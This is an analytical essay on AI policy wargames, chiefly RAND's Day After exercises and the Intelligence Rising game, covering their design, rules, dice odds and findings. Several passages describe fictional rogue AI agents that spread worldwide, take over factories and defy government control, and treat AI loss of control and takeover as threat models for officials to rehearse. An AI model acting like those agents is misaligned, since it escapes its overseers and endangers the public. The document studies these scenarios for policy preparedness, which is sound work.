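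The requests that depend on AI are fewer and less detailed. Participants wanted experts who could quickly capture and examine copies of the AI model, perhaps with help from AI companies. They also wanted rules of engagement for fighting software that acts on its own, and a better understanding of what might motivate it. At least some participants in every run wanted plans for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI for defence.

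Millot and colleagues said their findings had no statistical relevance and claimed only to have found the main schools of thought in Washington. The lists in the AGI reports can support a similar claim, but rankings are harder to interpret. Viral Uplift participants, for example, chose better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability. Ten runs are more persuasive than one, but all ten used the same pandemic scenario, and a crisis that begins with an undetected virus will make almost anyone want better detection.

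Robert Levine, a critic of crisis games, warned in the 1960s that readers would treat a game's results as confirmed policy conclusions if the wording allowed it. An earlier post by the same gaming blogger, *More on Crisis Games* (2007), summarises this objection and another, that playing through a plausible scenario can make it seem probable. Running one vivid scenario for dozens of officials could have that effect even if the organisers say it is not a prediction.

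### No one to answer the move

Thomas Schelling replied to Levine with a strict definition of a game. It had to have "at least two separate decision centers", with neither able to see the other's plans. He thought a game could produce real misunderstanding, bargaining and intimidation only under these conditions. The Day After exercise is not a game by this definition.

The omission matters most in the case of China. Participants who suspected China in the first turn wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They recognised that this would make it very hard to work with China if a rogue AI turned out to be responsible, but they could not see how their policy would look to China's leaders. Since the scenario includes similar attacks around the world, those leaders would probably be looking for a culprit too, and an American mobilisation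 near Taiwan might convince them that the United States was responsible. A week later, the American government would tell them that a rogue AI was to blame and ask for their help.

In Robot Insurgency, all four groups asked for a back channel to China to deal with rogue AI, but no one was playing China. The request is sensible, but a back channel works only if the other side trusts what comes through it, which a single team can't test. In a two-team game, Blue would have to find out whether Red believed its messages.

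In RAND's Cyber Surprise runs, which it reported on in March 2026, the players favoured aggressive action against China. There was no Chinese team, so they did not have to decide what to do if China retaliated, or if it offered a concession that made the next step look unnecessary. The result is a useful warning about the first instincts of people in such a meeting. It is little evidence of whether they would keep to the policy after a day of Chinese countermoves, and no evidence of whether the policy would work.

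Smith and colleagues hope eventually to have enough runs of a scenario to judge which policies would be best. Many runs could reliably show which policies American officials prefer, but someone has to play the opponent to test which of those policies would work against one.

A second team would not solve everything either. Averch and Lavin's two-team games at RAND also escalated quickly, partly because their Red players found it easiest to answer each move in kind. American analysts playing China might do the same. An easier improvement would be for the facilitator to spell out the risks of each option before the group chooses, as Jones advises for games without a proper reply. Or RAND could run parallel groups again, as it did in the 1990s, and let one of them play China for a single exchange of messages.

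### A second turn written in advance

The second turn of Robot Insurgency brings the same disaster whatever a group recommends in the first. A group that isolates the suspect data centres and takes self-driving vehicles off the roads would learn a week later that AI agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and so would a group that prepares to confront China. Jones would have objected in the first group's case, since he wanted the control team to drop a planned development once the players' moves had spoiled it.

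The fixed script gives every group nearly the same problem, so differences between groups come mostly from the people in them. The organisers also need no control group to work out results during a break. Finally, the script ensures that participants discuss the loss of control over AI, the subject the researchers most wanted to explore. Otherwise, a group that contained the attack in the first turn would finish without discussing it.

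The participants' review of their own decisions becomes less informative because the organisers had written the outcome before anyone chose a policy. Participants can ask whether they reasoned well from what they knew, but not whether their policy worked.

The script also helps to produce the report's most prominent finding, the need for better attribution. In the first turn, participants don't know the culprit, and the several suspects call for incompatible responses. In the second turn, they learn that it is the one few governments have prepared for. Almost any group would then conclude that it needed better attribution. This may well be true in the real world, and the 1995 exercises point the same way, but the four groups' agreement does not amount to four independent pieces of evidence. The lists of machines to shut down and systems to back up are less open to this objection, because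 participants had to come up with them on their own.

RAND also prepares some possible responses, which the players' fictional staffs present to them for discussion. This is realistic, since cabinet members seldom invent policy from nothing. Peter deLeon, who wrote about scenario design for RAND in 1973, thought a menu of options could make some choices look more attractive than others and discourage players from devising new ones. The Robot Insurgency players did go beyond the obvious choices, with ideas such as civilian robot-smashing. But every run included a menu, so it is impossible to tell whether the players would have approached the crisis differently without one.

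For future runs, Smith and colleagues suggest giving participants some of the things they asked for, such as better-protected infrastructure or a quick way to trace the attack. The format's main strength is that researchers can repeat a crisis with one thing changed, so they could compare runs to see how a new capability changes the discussion. But if the researchers still write the second turn beforehand, they will also have decided how much the capability helps.

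### Next year, with today's technology

The organisers usually set an AGI crisis 12 to 18 months ahead. They tell participants to assume that technology and world politics have not changed significantly, except as described in the scenario, and that the country's weak points are about the same as now. Robot Insurgency was set even closer, with its first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, within about a year of the first run.

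The dates fall within the range that Jones advised. The assumption about technology also has a long history at RAND. In his 1964 reply to Levine, Jones said that a useful scenario set three or four years in the future could begin with "today's newspapers" and add only tomorrow's equipment. Molander and colleagues made a similar choice in 1995, when they picked a Persian Gulf crisis over one with China, partly because participants would find it more familiar, and then filled the scenario with the most severe cyber threats they thought credible.

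In a crisis between states, this works because new equipment usually leaves governments, alliances and quarrels much as they were. Smith and colleagues justify their short horizon by citing how quickly AI is improving. That pace is a good reason to study a crisis that could happen soon, but it is also a reason to doubt that other technology will stay the same until then.

Robot Insurgency gives most of its future technology to the attackers. AI agents can seize factories on several continents, while the committee has roughly today's government, staff and computers. If AI had reached that level, companies and armed forces would probably be using similar systems for defence, and officials might be relying on AI for the analysis that the participants said they lacked. The participants planned AI-enabled defence as a future project, but it might already be running when the crisis began. The exercise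 may therefore exaggerate the government's helplessness. It may also leave out dangers from the defence itself, such as a committee taking advice from an AI system that the rogue agents have compromised.

A two-hour session may have no good alternative to assuming a near-present world. A briefing on a transformed economy and military would use up most of the time, and participants would still fill the gaps with what they know about the present. The assumption suits questions about the first days of an unexpected crisis, but it is a poor fit for questions about what happens as AI keeps improving, because the game covers only one week and holds technology fixed.

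### An adversary without known motives

The agents in the second turn of Robot Insurgency fail Jones's test of rough predictability. They don't communicate, they have no known goals, and no expert in the room has dealt with anything like them. A control group playing them would have to invent their behaviour from one move to the next.

RAND avoids the problem by not having anyone play the agents. They do what the script describes, and then the exercise ends. They resemble Nature in the Social Science Division's game, a role that supplied famines and other events no government controlled. A committee can order backups and isolate data centres without understanding the agents, just as it can respond to a famine without considering motives.

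This stops working when the committee wants to influence the agents. The participants had to guess at the agents' goals before they could recommend a response, and they asked for an analysis of a rogue AI's psychology to help someone communicate with it. Every group also wanted to counterattack. An electromagnetic pulse would be a reasonable risk or a terrible mistake depending on whether the agents would hide, retaliate against the power grid or ignore the attack. The exercise ends before anyone has to settle that question, so the participants never learn the consequences of their guesses.

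The designers could make such guesses less arbitrary by giving the committee evidence of the agents' goals, such as a record of which systems they attacked first and which they left alone. Participants would then have a basis for disagreeing about the agents, as Jones's diplomats had for disagreeing about a foreign minister.

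## How RAND's exercises represent AI companies

The players in Robot Insurgency were all officials and analysts, so nobody could speak for the companies whose help the president's advisers kept needing. The advisers wanted a selective shutdown, but could carry it out only with the help of the firms, some of them foreign, that built, sold and used the machines. Smith and colleagues also record comments that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the rogue agents were doing.

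Other exercises in the series involve companies more directly. RAND has written a company into the plot, had one receive government support, and asked players to act as business leaders.

### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the subject of the series' first report, published by Predd and colleagues in October 2025. Participants must respond to China's crash programme to reach AGI, and then to an American company that says it has already reached AGI and wants government support.

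The company appears only in a news item in the second turn, where it makes a claim and asks for help. Participants can question the expert who briefs them, but they can't question the company.

The company claims that its system has passed a certain performance threshold and that passing it amounts to AGI. Engineers could check the first part by repeating the tests, but the second depends on a definition that specialists dispute. Participants found that they had to judge whether the company was right before they could say what to do. They had the same problem with China's timetable, which implied that AGI was only a year's work away. The American claim should be easier to check, because the system already exists in the United States, where the committee's own government makes the laws. But participants receive both the company's claim and China's timetable in a briefing, and can only argue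 about them.

Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, which depended partly on what they meant by AGI. If AGI only has to match people, a country that gets there six months late might end up with much the same technology. But Smith and colleagues note that some definitions stress an ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. In that case, the leader might use those six months to get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. Participants who expected such a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures.

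The company's choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, because a firm that wants public money has an obvious reason to describe its achievement in whatever way makes the government hurry. An official who could question the firm's chief executive would presumably ask about that choice first.

Participants also had to guess what the company needed. They debated what was holding AI developers back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give developers proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. An AI executive could have told them which of these mattered, but would also have had an incentive to ask for all of them.

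Participants disagreed most sharply about the purpose of helping. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American development. Those who were more concerned about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. That would probably require the company to slow down just after announcing its success, but the committee could recommend it without hearing from the people who would have to stop work.

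In summing up the six runs, Girven lists credible technical verification and a workable way to engage the leading AI labs among the recurring needs. Officials plausibly lack both, but the runs offer little evidence about what terms a company would accept, because participants designed their side of the relationship with nobody playing the companies. Participants in Robot Insurgency likewise had no counterpart when they asked for a back channel to China.

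### FlowGPT and its government backers

In the European exercises, the government has already chosen its company when play begins, which makes for a more awkward starting position. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and RAND published the results in July 2026. The three sessions involved senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members over two turns, following the Day After method.

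FlowGPT is a fictional frontier AI model. The state has funded its developer and publicly backed it as a national champion. Criminals are now using the model for large-scale cyberattacks.

Ministers who act against the developer therefore have to admit they failed to govern a product they had promoted. They also damage a company they regard as a strategic asset, and face the political and economic consequences. Although nobody plays the developer, the scenario gives it some power over the players. The company in Two Moonshots has no such history with the government, and the committee can turn down its request without admitting a mistake.

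The developer also had most of the information about FlowGPT's risks. Officials had no reliable way to assess those risks themselves, so they relied on assessments that the developer volunteered and that might be biased in its favour. They concluded that governments need their own technical capacity to evaluate models and regular information from developers. They thought public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to get that information.

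Taken together with Two Moonshots, this suggests that a government should make access to the model a condition of its support before it hands over the money, when it has the most leverage. The American participants were deciding whether to support a company, while the Europeans were dealing with the consequences of having done so. Neither exercise covers both stages, but a longer version could have the same group negotiate the support in one turn and deal with the consequences of its terms in the next.

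Dependence on the developer probably affects another of the officials' requests. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem, and wanted thresholds agreed in advance to settle this. But the developer may be the first to see misuse of its model, in its usage records. If a threshold depends on the number of attacks that used FlowGPT, the developer's reporting will partly determine when the government thinks the crisis has begun.

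In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and run it on their own machines. The Cabinet therefore loses the leverage it had in the first turn, when criminals depended on FlowGPT and ministers could press its developer to restrict access or strengthen safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT might now hurt the national champion while the attackers switch to the competitor's model, which they can run without any company's permission.

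This prewritten second turn works better than the one in Robot Insurgency, where the disaster grows even if participants took sensible steps to contain it. A competitor could plausibly release its model whatever a European Cabinet had decided about FlowGPT, so the turn can test whether the players' first plan relied too heavily on one company's cooperation without overriding their decisions.

Without that leverage, many of the remaining options are defensive. The officials discussed simulating attacks on critical systems to find weaknesses, but no national agency had a baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed. They thought specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk would do more good than broad public warnings or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. International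 negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

The competitor's arrival also cuts short the relationship between the government and FlowGPT's developer. The developer might respond by offering the government more help, demanding protection from the competitor, or releasing its own weights to keep its users. Each response would give the Cabinet a different problem, and a player representing the developer could have chosen among them.

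### Business leaders as players

A game can include players from companies without representing a company. Girven counts industry leaders among the players in the series, and RAND lists them among the people its games are meant to prepare. But in the exercises described so far, players take government roles, so an executive might play the secretary of commerce. Smith and colleagues write that in other runs, participants have no fictional role and draw on their own experience to address particular issues.

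In the 1990s, Molander and colleagues at RAND also brought people from the telecommunications and information systems industries into their exercises on information warfare, alongside senior national security figures. Such players can correct misunderstandings about how a network works or how fast a firm could repair it. But if their task is to help a group advise the president, they have no reason to defend their employer's profits or secrets during play.

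In the Business and Civil Society scenario, players instead acted as leaders of businesses and civil society organisations and dealt with problems caused by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on Society Speaks' website, where the public votes on policy statements, repeats this short description from RAND.

RAND later combined these games with others that used an Economic Crisis scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) synthesised 26 games held from April 2025 to May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society, so the person playing an executive was not necessarily an executive.

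Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The main conclusion was that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. It focused on the government's tools even though many participants came from outside government. Two Moonshots participants worried more about who would reach AGI first, but their scenario was a technological race rather than an economic collapse, which may explain the difference better than who the players were.

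"Business" is also a broad category. Most firms buy AI rather than develop it, and the head of a supermarket chain may know no more than a Treasury official about whether a lab has built AGI. That executive would still be useful in an economic scenario, because they could say a lot about how quickly an employer would replace its staff. To represent the company in Two Moonshots, RAND would need someone who knows how an AI developer works.

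In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) give the fullest account of what companies could do themselves. They drew on five RAND-designed exercises, a literature review and interviews with people in business and civil society. They think companies that develop and deploy AI should manage the technical risks because these companies are closest to the source. The leading developers, cloud providers and companies with high-risk uses could each maintain a dedicated AI risk function, with a formal way to raise concerns with senior management. They could also write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

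Smaller firms could start with less, such as making a named executive responsible, listing where they use AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure a person can override the system when the consequences are serious. Large buyers, investors and insurers could reward careful developers by including safety in their purchasing rules and checks. Employers, unions and community organisations could prepare for job losses and retrain workers. Cibralic and colleagues chose actions they consider feasible under existing laws and market conditions.

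This differs sharply from the advice of the government groups, who wanted the state to test models, coordinate shutdowns and negotiate with other countries. The contrast doesn't show that the participants' backgrounds caused it, because their tasks also differed. A group playing the National Security Council has to advise the president, while a group of business leaders will tend to discuss what businesses can do. The scenarios differed too, and Cibralic and colleagues relied on more than games. RAND could make a fairer comparison by giving Two Moonshots to a group of AI executives and a group of officials, with both playing the president's committee. This could test whether the executives were quicker to believe the company or more generous with public money.

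The two sets of advice also conflict on who should assess the developer's risks. A safety case is the developer's own account of them, which is what the European officials had and could not trust. It would help them only if someone outside the company could check it. Insurers and large customers might do so, since they could lose money if the developer is wrong, but they would need much of the technical expertise that governments lack. Business players who recommend safety cases and officials who recommend independent testing may both think they have solved the problem before they have agreed on who sees the model.

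### A company with no moves of its own

Suppose the committee in Two Moonshots offers the company money, quicker approval for power plants and some classified data in return for letting government scientists test the model before anyone else uses it. The committee would send this to the president as a recommendation, and the session would end.

If somebody were playing the company, it could refuse, perhaps because its leaders feared that the tests would expose trade secrets or because investors would provide the money without conditions. The committee would then have to decide whether to force the company to cooperate and whether it had the legal power to do so, which is much harder than deciding whether to help.

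More likely, the company would bargain. It might ask for the data now and offer the tests in three months. Officials who believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage will find any delay terrible, and the company can use their impatience to get better terms. This belief pushed some participants towards a more aggressive policy, but it would weaken their position with the company. No run of Two Moonshots could show this, because the exercise had no participant who could exploit the officials' impatience.

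Adding a company team alone would not make the bargaining realistic, because written moves are poorly suited to negotiation. RAND could adopt Jones's remedy and appoint a negotiator from each side.

Concealment would be easier to include. The organisers could tell the company's player in a private note, for example, that the model had passed the threshold only on tasks much like those in its training, and let the player decide how much to reveal. Officials would have to get the truth from a developer who knew more than they did, which is what the Europeans found so difficult, and they would learn in the debrief how well they had done. When the company is only an inject, the organisers never have to decide whether its claim is true, so participants who believed the company and those who doubted it can both leave thinking they were right.

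The company also loses control over timing, because the organisers decide in both scenarios when the government hears about events. A real developer can choose when to approach officials, and it may tell its investors or release its model first. It might even hold its request until a Chinese programme has alarmed officials in Washington. In the second turn of Two Moonshots, the request arrives at about that moment, but participants have no reason to wonder whether the company planned the timing.

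Using real company staff would solve only some of this. In June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US government and industry, held a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 experts took part, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The incident was confidential, but one aim was to explore how companies and the government could share information about current threats. Real staff are useful for this because they know what their companies can detect and whom they would call. But they are less likely to show what a company might hide, since they have a strong incentive to play a helpful company in front of officials, customers and competitors. A former employee or an outside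 analyst would be freer to play an uncooperative one.

### The case for leaving companies out

A good argument for government-only play is that it rehearses the decisions officials would face. Company chief executives don't sit on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. If a company said it had built AGI, the committee's members would probably hear about it in a briefing, perhaps along with a request for money, and would have to advise the president before they could check the claim. An inject reproduces that situation quite well.

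Officials also need to find out where they disagree with each other before they deal with a company. The Two Moonshots groups disagreed about what AGI was, how much time they had and whether to compete with China or seek an agreement. A forceful company player could easily have used up the two hours haggling. RAND's analysts would then have learned more from the notes about one person's negotiating skill than about gaps in the government's preparations. Officials may also speak more freely about compelling a company to cooperate when none of its employees are listening.

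These exercises mainly produce a list of things the government lacks, and much of that list does not depend on how a company behaves. For example, a government that cannot test an advanced model has a problem whether or not the developer is honest.

Cibralic and colleagues, however, argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the frontier work and the technology is moving faster than regulation. If they are right, companies will make some of the most important decisions before the president's committee meets, including what to build, what to test and whom to tell. A government-only exercise starts after those decisions. It is still a sensible way to find out what officials need to know and prepare, but it is a poor test of whether a partnership with AI developers would work. Participants in nearly all of these exercises asked for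 some such partnership.

RAND could partly test this within the two-hour format. In Two Moonshots, the expert who gives the second briefing could instead play the company's chief executive, with a private note about what the model can really do and what terms the company would accept. The committee could question the executive, make an offer and hear the answer in the time the briefing now takes. The executive would still face no competing developer. Representing competition would require at least two companies, each with its own team, as in Intelligence Rising, a game developed outside RAND.

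## Intelligence Rising and its technology tree

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the United States, China and two large technology companies. In an afternoon, they play through ten or more years of AI development. The game tracks research with a technology tree, a chart of capabilities in which players must reach earlier ones before pursuing later ones. Dice rolls determine whether the research succeeds. The first games had no technology tree or fixed teams.

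### From free play to written rules

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, date the first attempt to July 2017. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tried out a role-play about AI strategy with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*, the game was inspired by a three-person session in Oxford that year, which "did not end well". Avin also made a general case for role-play in a book chapter, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. According to a note to the chapter, that argument led directly to the game.

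Avin developed the game over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. In the unstructured games, players chose their own roles in governments, companies, armed forces or campaign groups, and could try anything they had time for. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated, took private and public actions, and then heard a "world update" from the facilitator, who decided the outcome, sometimes using a random number.

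The facilitator asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. The results could be strange. One game, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and a universal basic income that kept most people content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Several sources reported that somebody had built AGI, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

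That game included a precise unemployment figure, but the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had. This was the format's main weakness. Avin and colleagues write that results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how AI and politics work. They tried to improve this picture by keeping up with research, and they let players dispute rulings in the debrief. But a player who knew less than the facilitator could hardly correct a bad assumption about where AI research was heading.

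Unstructured play also made it hard to find patterns. If one game ended in a treaty and the next in a war, the difference could have come from the players, the roles they chose, the opening date or the facilitator's opinions. According to CSER, adding rules also made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people participate fully, and allowed facilitators with less expertise to run them.

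By 2019 the designers had a partly structured game for eight players. Each government had a president and a defence minister or secretary, and each company, Alphabet and Tencent, had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. A five-day workshop in Oxford late that summer produced the first complete set of rules. But two of the five versions that CSER lists are still free-form, one for large groups and one for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

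### The gaming literature behind it

The designers' papers place the game in the general tradition of war games. Avin and colleagues start with Prussian military games and move on to later ones about diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. Their only RAND reference is a 1997 report on cyberspace security. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention RAND as the place where Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis, but they don't cite his help with RAND's political game. Neither literature review mentions Goldhamer, Speier, Schelling or Jones. The early version of Intelligence Rising closely resembles the Social Science Division's game, with a referee, secret moves and a review at the end, but the papers document no borrowing from it.

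Avin and colleagues based their choice of role-play on five conditions that make a problem suited to it. Three come from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on several actors' interacting decisions, nobody has a clear list of the options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two come from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong: large changes are expected, and the decision-makers are in conflict. AI development fairly clearly meets all five.

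They also had some evidence that the method works. Green, Graefe and Armstrong found that both experts and novices were poor at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles against each other did much better. But those groups were forecasting a choice, while players of Intelligence Rising also have to work out what an unfamiliar technology can do, and role-play gives them no obvious advantage there.

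### Companies at the table

In the structured game, each team usually has two or three people. All four teams commit to their decisions before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves all the decisions at once. Four teams is also the most Jones thought a control group could handle, although the designers do not cite that limit.

Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which the players write in their own words. They might propose a treaty, break up a company, poach a rival's researchers or send ships to Taiwan. With only two actions, the team has to prioritize. It also allocates its "AI talent", a stock of researchers, to basic research or to products and other applications. It can keep its research and one of its two policy actions secret.

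Four scores measure each team's resources. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, gives examples of their uses. Teams use hard power for military action, soft power to shape public opinion, attract talent and get laws passed, and cyber power to hack other teams or defend against them. The fourth score, budget, can buy talent or strengthen the other three.

These rules give a company choices it did not have in Two Moonshots. Alphabet's players can turn down a request from the American government, or agree to it in public while continuing a secret project. They can also approach Tencent, or even the Chinese government. In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances between a government and its own company, between governments, and between the heads of rival AI labs.

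Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had at least some idea of the goals and powers of an American president, but not of those of a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI lab. The designers wrote information sheets for each organisation and character. Players can learn from a sheet that Alphabet earns its money from advertising, but they can't get from it the kind of experience that RAND's former officials bring to a meeting of the National Security Council. Without that experience, players may give a chief executive the motives they already expect one to have.

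### One turn with numbers

According to the slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. Under the rules that Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. The odds in the example below are illustrative because the starting scores are invented. The example also assumes that a project needs only one success, and that a policy action gets one die for each point of power behind it.

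Each die fails two times in three. With *n* dice, the chance that all of them fail is (2/3)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

| Units of talent on the project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 91% |

On the first turn, Alphabet has four units of talent. Its players want a technology from the slides called General Language Model, which would bring them one more unit of talent. It would also let them develop a product, Prompt Continuation, worth one point of budget, and a capability, Automated Propaganda, worth one point of soft power. Alphabet announces the project and puts all four units on it, while Tencent secretly puts its three units on the same technology.

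The American team uses a policy action, backed by two points of soft power, to propose joint safety tests. The Chinese team secretly puts two points of cyber power into stealing Alphabet's research. Each action has a 56 per cent chance of success.

The facilitator rolls a 2, a 5, a 3 and a 6 for Alphabet, which succeeds. Tencent rolls a 1 and two 4s and fails. The American proposal gets a 3 and a 1, so it fails too. China rolls a 6 and a 2, and the theft works.

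After two years of game time, all players learn in the world update that Alphabet has a general language model and that the talks on safety tests ended without an agreement. Alphabet now has five units of talent, and its next project's chance of success rises from 80 to 87 per cent. Tencent's players learn privately that their project failed, and the other players don't learn that it existed.

When the Chinese team's hackers get in, the facilitator, not the dice, decides what they found and whether Alphabet noticed. This part of the game is as free-form as it was in 2017. The facilitator might hand over the whole technology, or only give China an extra die if it researches the same technology next turn.

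The example also contains an incentive to race. Alphabet and Tencent roll seven dice between them, which gives a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them gets the technology. If Tencent had kept its researchers off the project, the chance would still have been 80 per cent. Its players could reasonably conclude that holding back would make them lose their place in the race and hardly slow the technology.

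Jones's worry that an unlucky roll could derail a game matters less here, since a team whose project fails normally loses one turn and can try again. Dice also protect the facilitator from suspicion of favouritism. Because the cards list each technology's effects in advance, the facilitator can resolve four teams' moves quickly. A round takes about 30 minutes, a small fraction of the time a cycle takes in Jones's game.

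### Winning, losing and the policy tree

The designers held a second workshop in February 2020. The pandemic then forced them to move the game online. They ran it with Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and changed the rules at the same time.

They first simplified the tree. In the earlier version, so many research options opened up as AI advanced that players chose at random, took the first one that looked good enough, or fixed on a distant goal. The new tree has two lanes, each with numbered levels. One lane covers AI that works with language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments.

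At the fourth and highest level, research leads to two possible systems. One is AGI, which the game defines more narrowly than usual as an agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised AI services that together can do what an AGI could. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

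The new rules also set conditions for ending the game. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if one of its four scores is at least three points above the next highest and keeps that lead for a full turn. Everybody loses if a counter called global stability falls to zero, or if somebody develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

The three-point rule gives the other teams a deadline. If China's cyber power reaches six and nobody else has more than three, they have one turn to bring China's score down or raise their own. An attack is an obvious way to do it. Real governments also fear that a rival will get too far ahead, but they have no rule that sets the threshold or the deadline. The slides include both an instruction to act as the characters would and the conditions for winning, so a player who attacks the leader may be staying in character or trying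 to win.

Another addition was a set of predefined "concerns", harmful side effects of AI applications that players can try to reduce. The 2019 version had combined such effects in a single measure called "world chaos". Separate concerns are easier to discuss, and a player has to use an action to address each one. A government that deals with two concerns in a turn uses both of its policy actions, leaving none for a treaty or for planning ahead.

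In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. It could help teams that run out of ideas for policies. But because it is a menu, players may invent less, as Peter deLeon warned.

The teams have also changed with the industry. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reported that the company teams could be firms such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and that larger groups could add Google or another company. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". RAND keeps its sessions to two hours by leaving out the rules, the rivals and most of the turns. Some players have written their own games. One, *agi development role playing game*, has four groups with secret goals and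 weaknesses, and five rounds, each covering three years.

### Forty-three games

From September 2020 to July 2024, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play. Their 2025 study collects what they learned. It covers only games without the policy tree, so it describes an older form of the game than the 2023 version.

Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led the exercise. The group first agreed on three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines and behaviour kept recurring, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. The three facilitators wrote down their answers separately, then together sorted them into clusters on an online whiteboard and discussed what each cluster meant.

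To refresh their memories, the facilitators had forms that they were supposed to fill in after every game, listing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. They completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games, which may have filled some of the gaps. The study's claims about what happened in "most games" still rest partly on what three people remember from up to four years earlier.

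*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 preprint, lists in a table twelve recurring patterns and the game mechanics behind them. The best known is the race between companies. Firms usually told governments how much they cared about safety, then often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. This finding could not have come from RAND's exercises, because it depends on companies making private moves that differ from their public ones. But the dice and victory rules reward racing, so the games are better evidence of how a company might hide a race than of how likely a race is.

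Each company also tended to side with its own government. The usual line-up of two countries and one company from each encourages this. A game with two American companies, such as OpenAI and Google, or with a company from a third country, would be a harder test of whether nationality matters so much.

Governments that were falling behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. This is the most worrying pattern, and the one where it matters most how much the rules contributed. The victory conditions give the losing side a strong reason to act before the game ends, but a real government that expected a rival's AI to be decisive would have a similar reason. Although the games make this danger easy to understand, they can't show whether real leaders would hold that belief firmly enough to start a war.

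Theft was more common than war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the theft of AI model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most frequent events across all the games. The thieves often worked in secret, and the victims found out near the end that a rival had what they had spent years developing. Secret cyber actions are easy to take in the game, so the frequency of theft there is weak evidence of how common it will be in reality. The victims' surprise is more informative, because players often neglected their own security even though they knew that every team had a cyber score.

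Companies kept releasing new technology, and governments usually struggled to keep up, adopting policies that mostly reacted to the last problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns unless governments regulate or prepare early. The pattern is therefore partly an assumption, but the games also showed that most government players failed to break this pattern, although the rules allowed them to.

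The facilitators also saw at least one team become a champion of AI safety in almost every game, sometimes halfway through, although they admit that a player's own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power could explain this. Good endings nearly always required coordination between competitors. Pausing before AGI or CAIS also often prevented a catastrophe, but the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic. If they are right, the games are better evidence that a pause works under the game's rules than that anyone would agree to one.

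Players were most sceptical about a future in which one company becomes rich enough to take control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that players failed to imagine it, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. A facilitator who followed Jones and ruled by what players find plausible might have dropped this future from the game. Intelligence Rising keeps it because its rules let a company win by getting its budget three points ahead.

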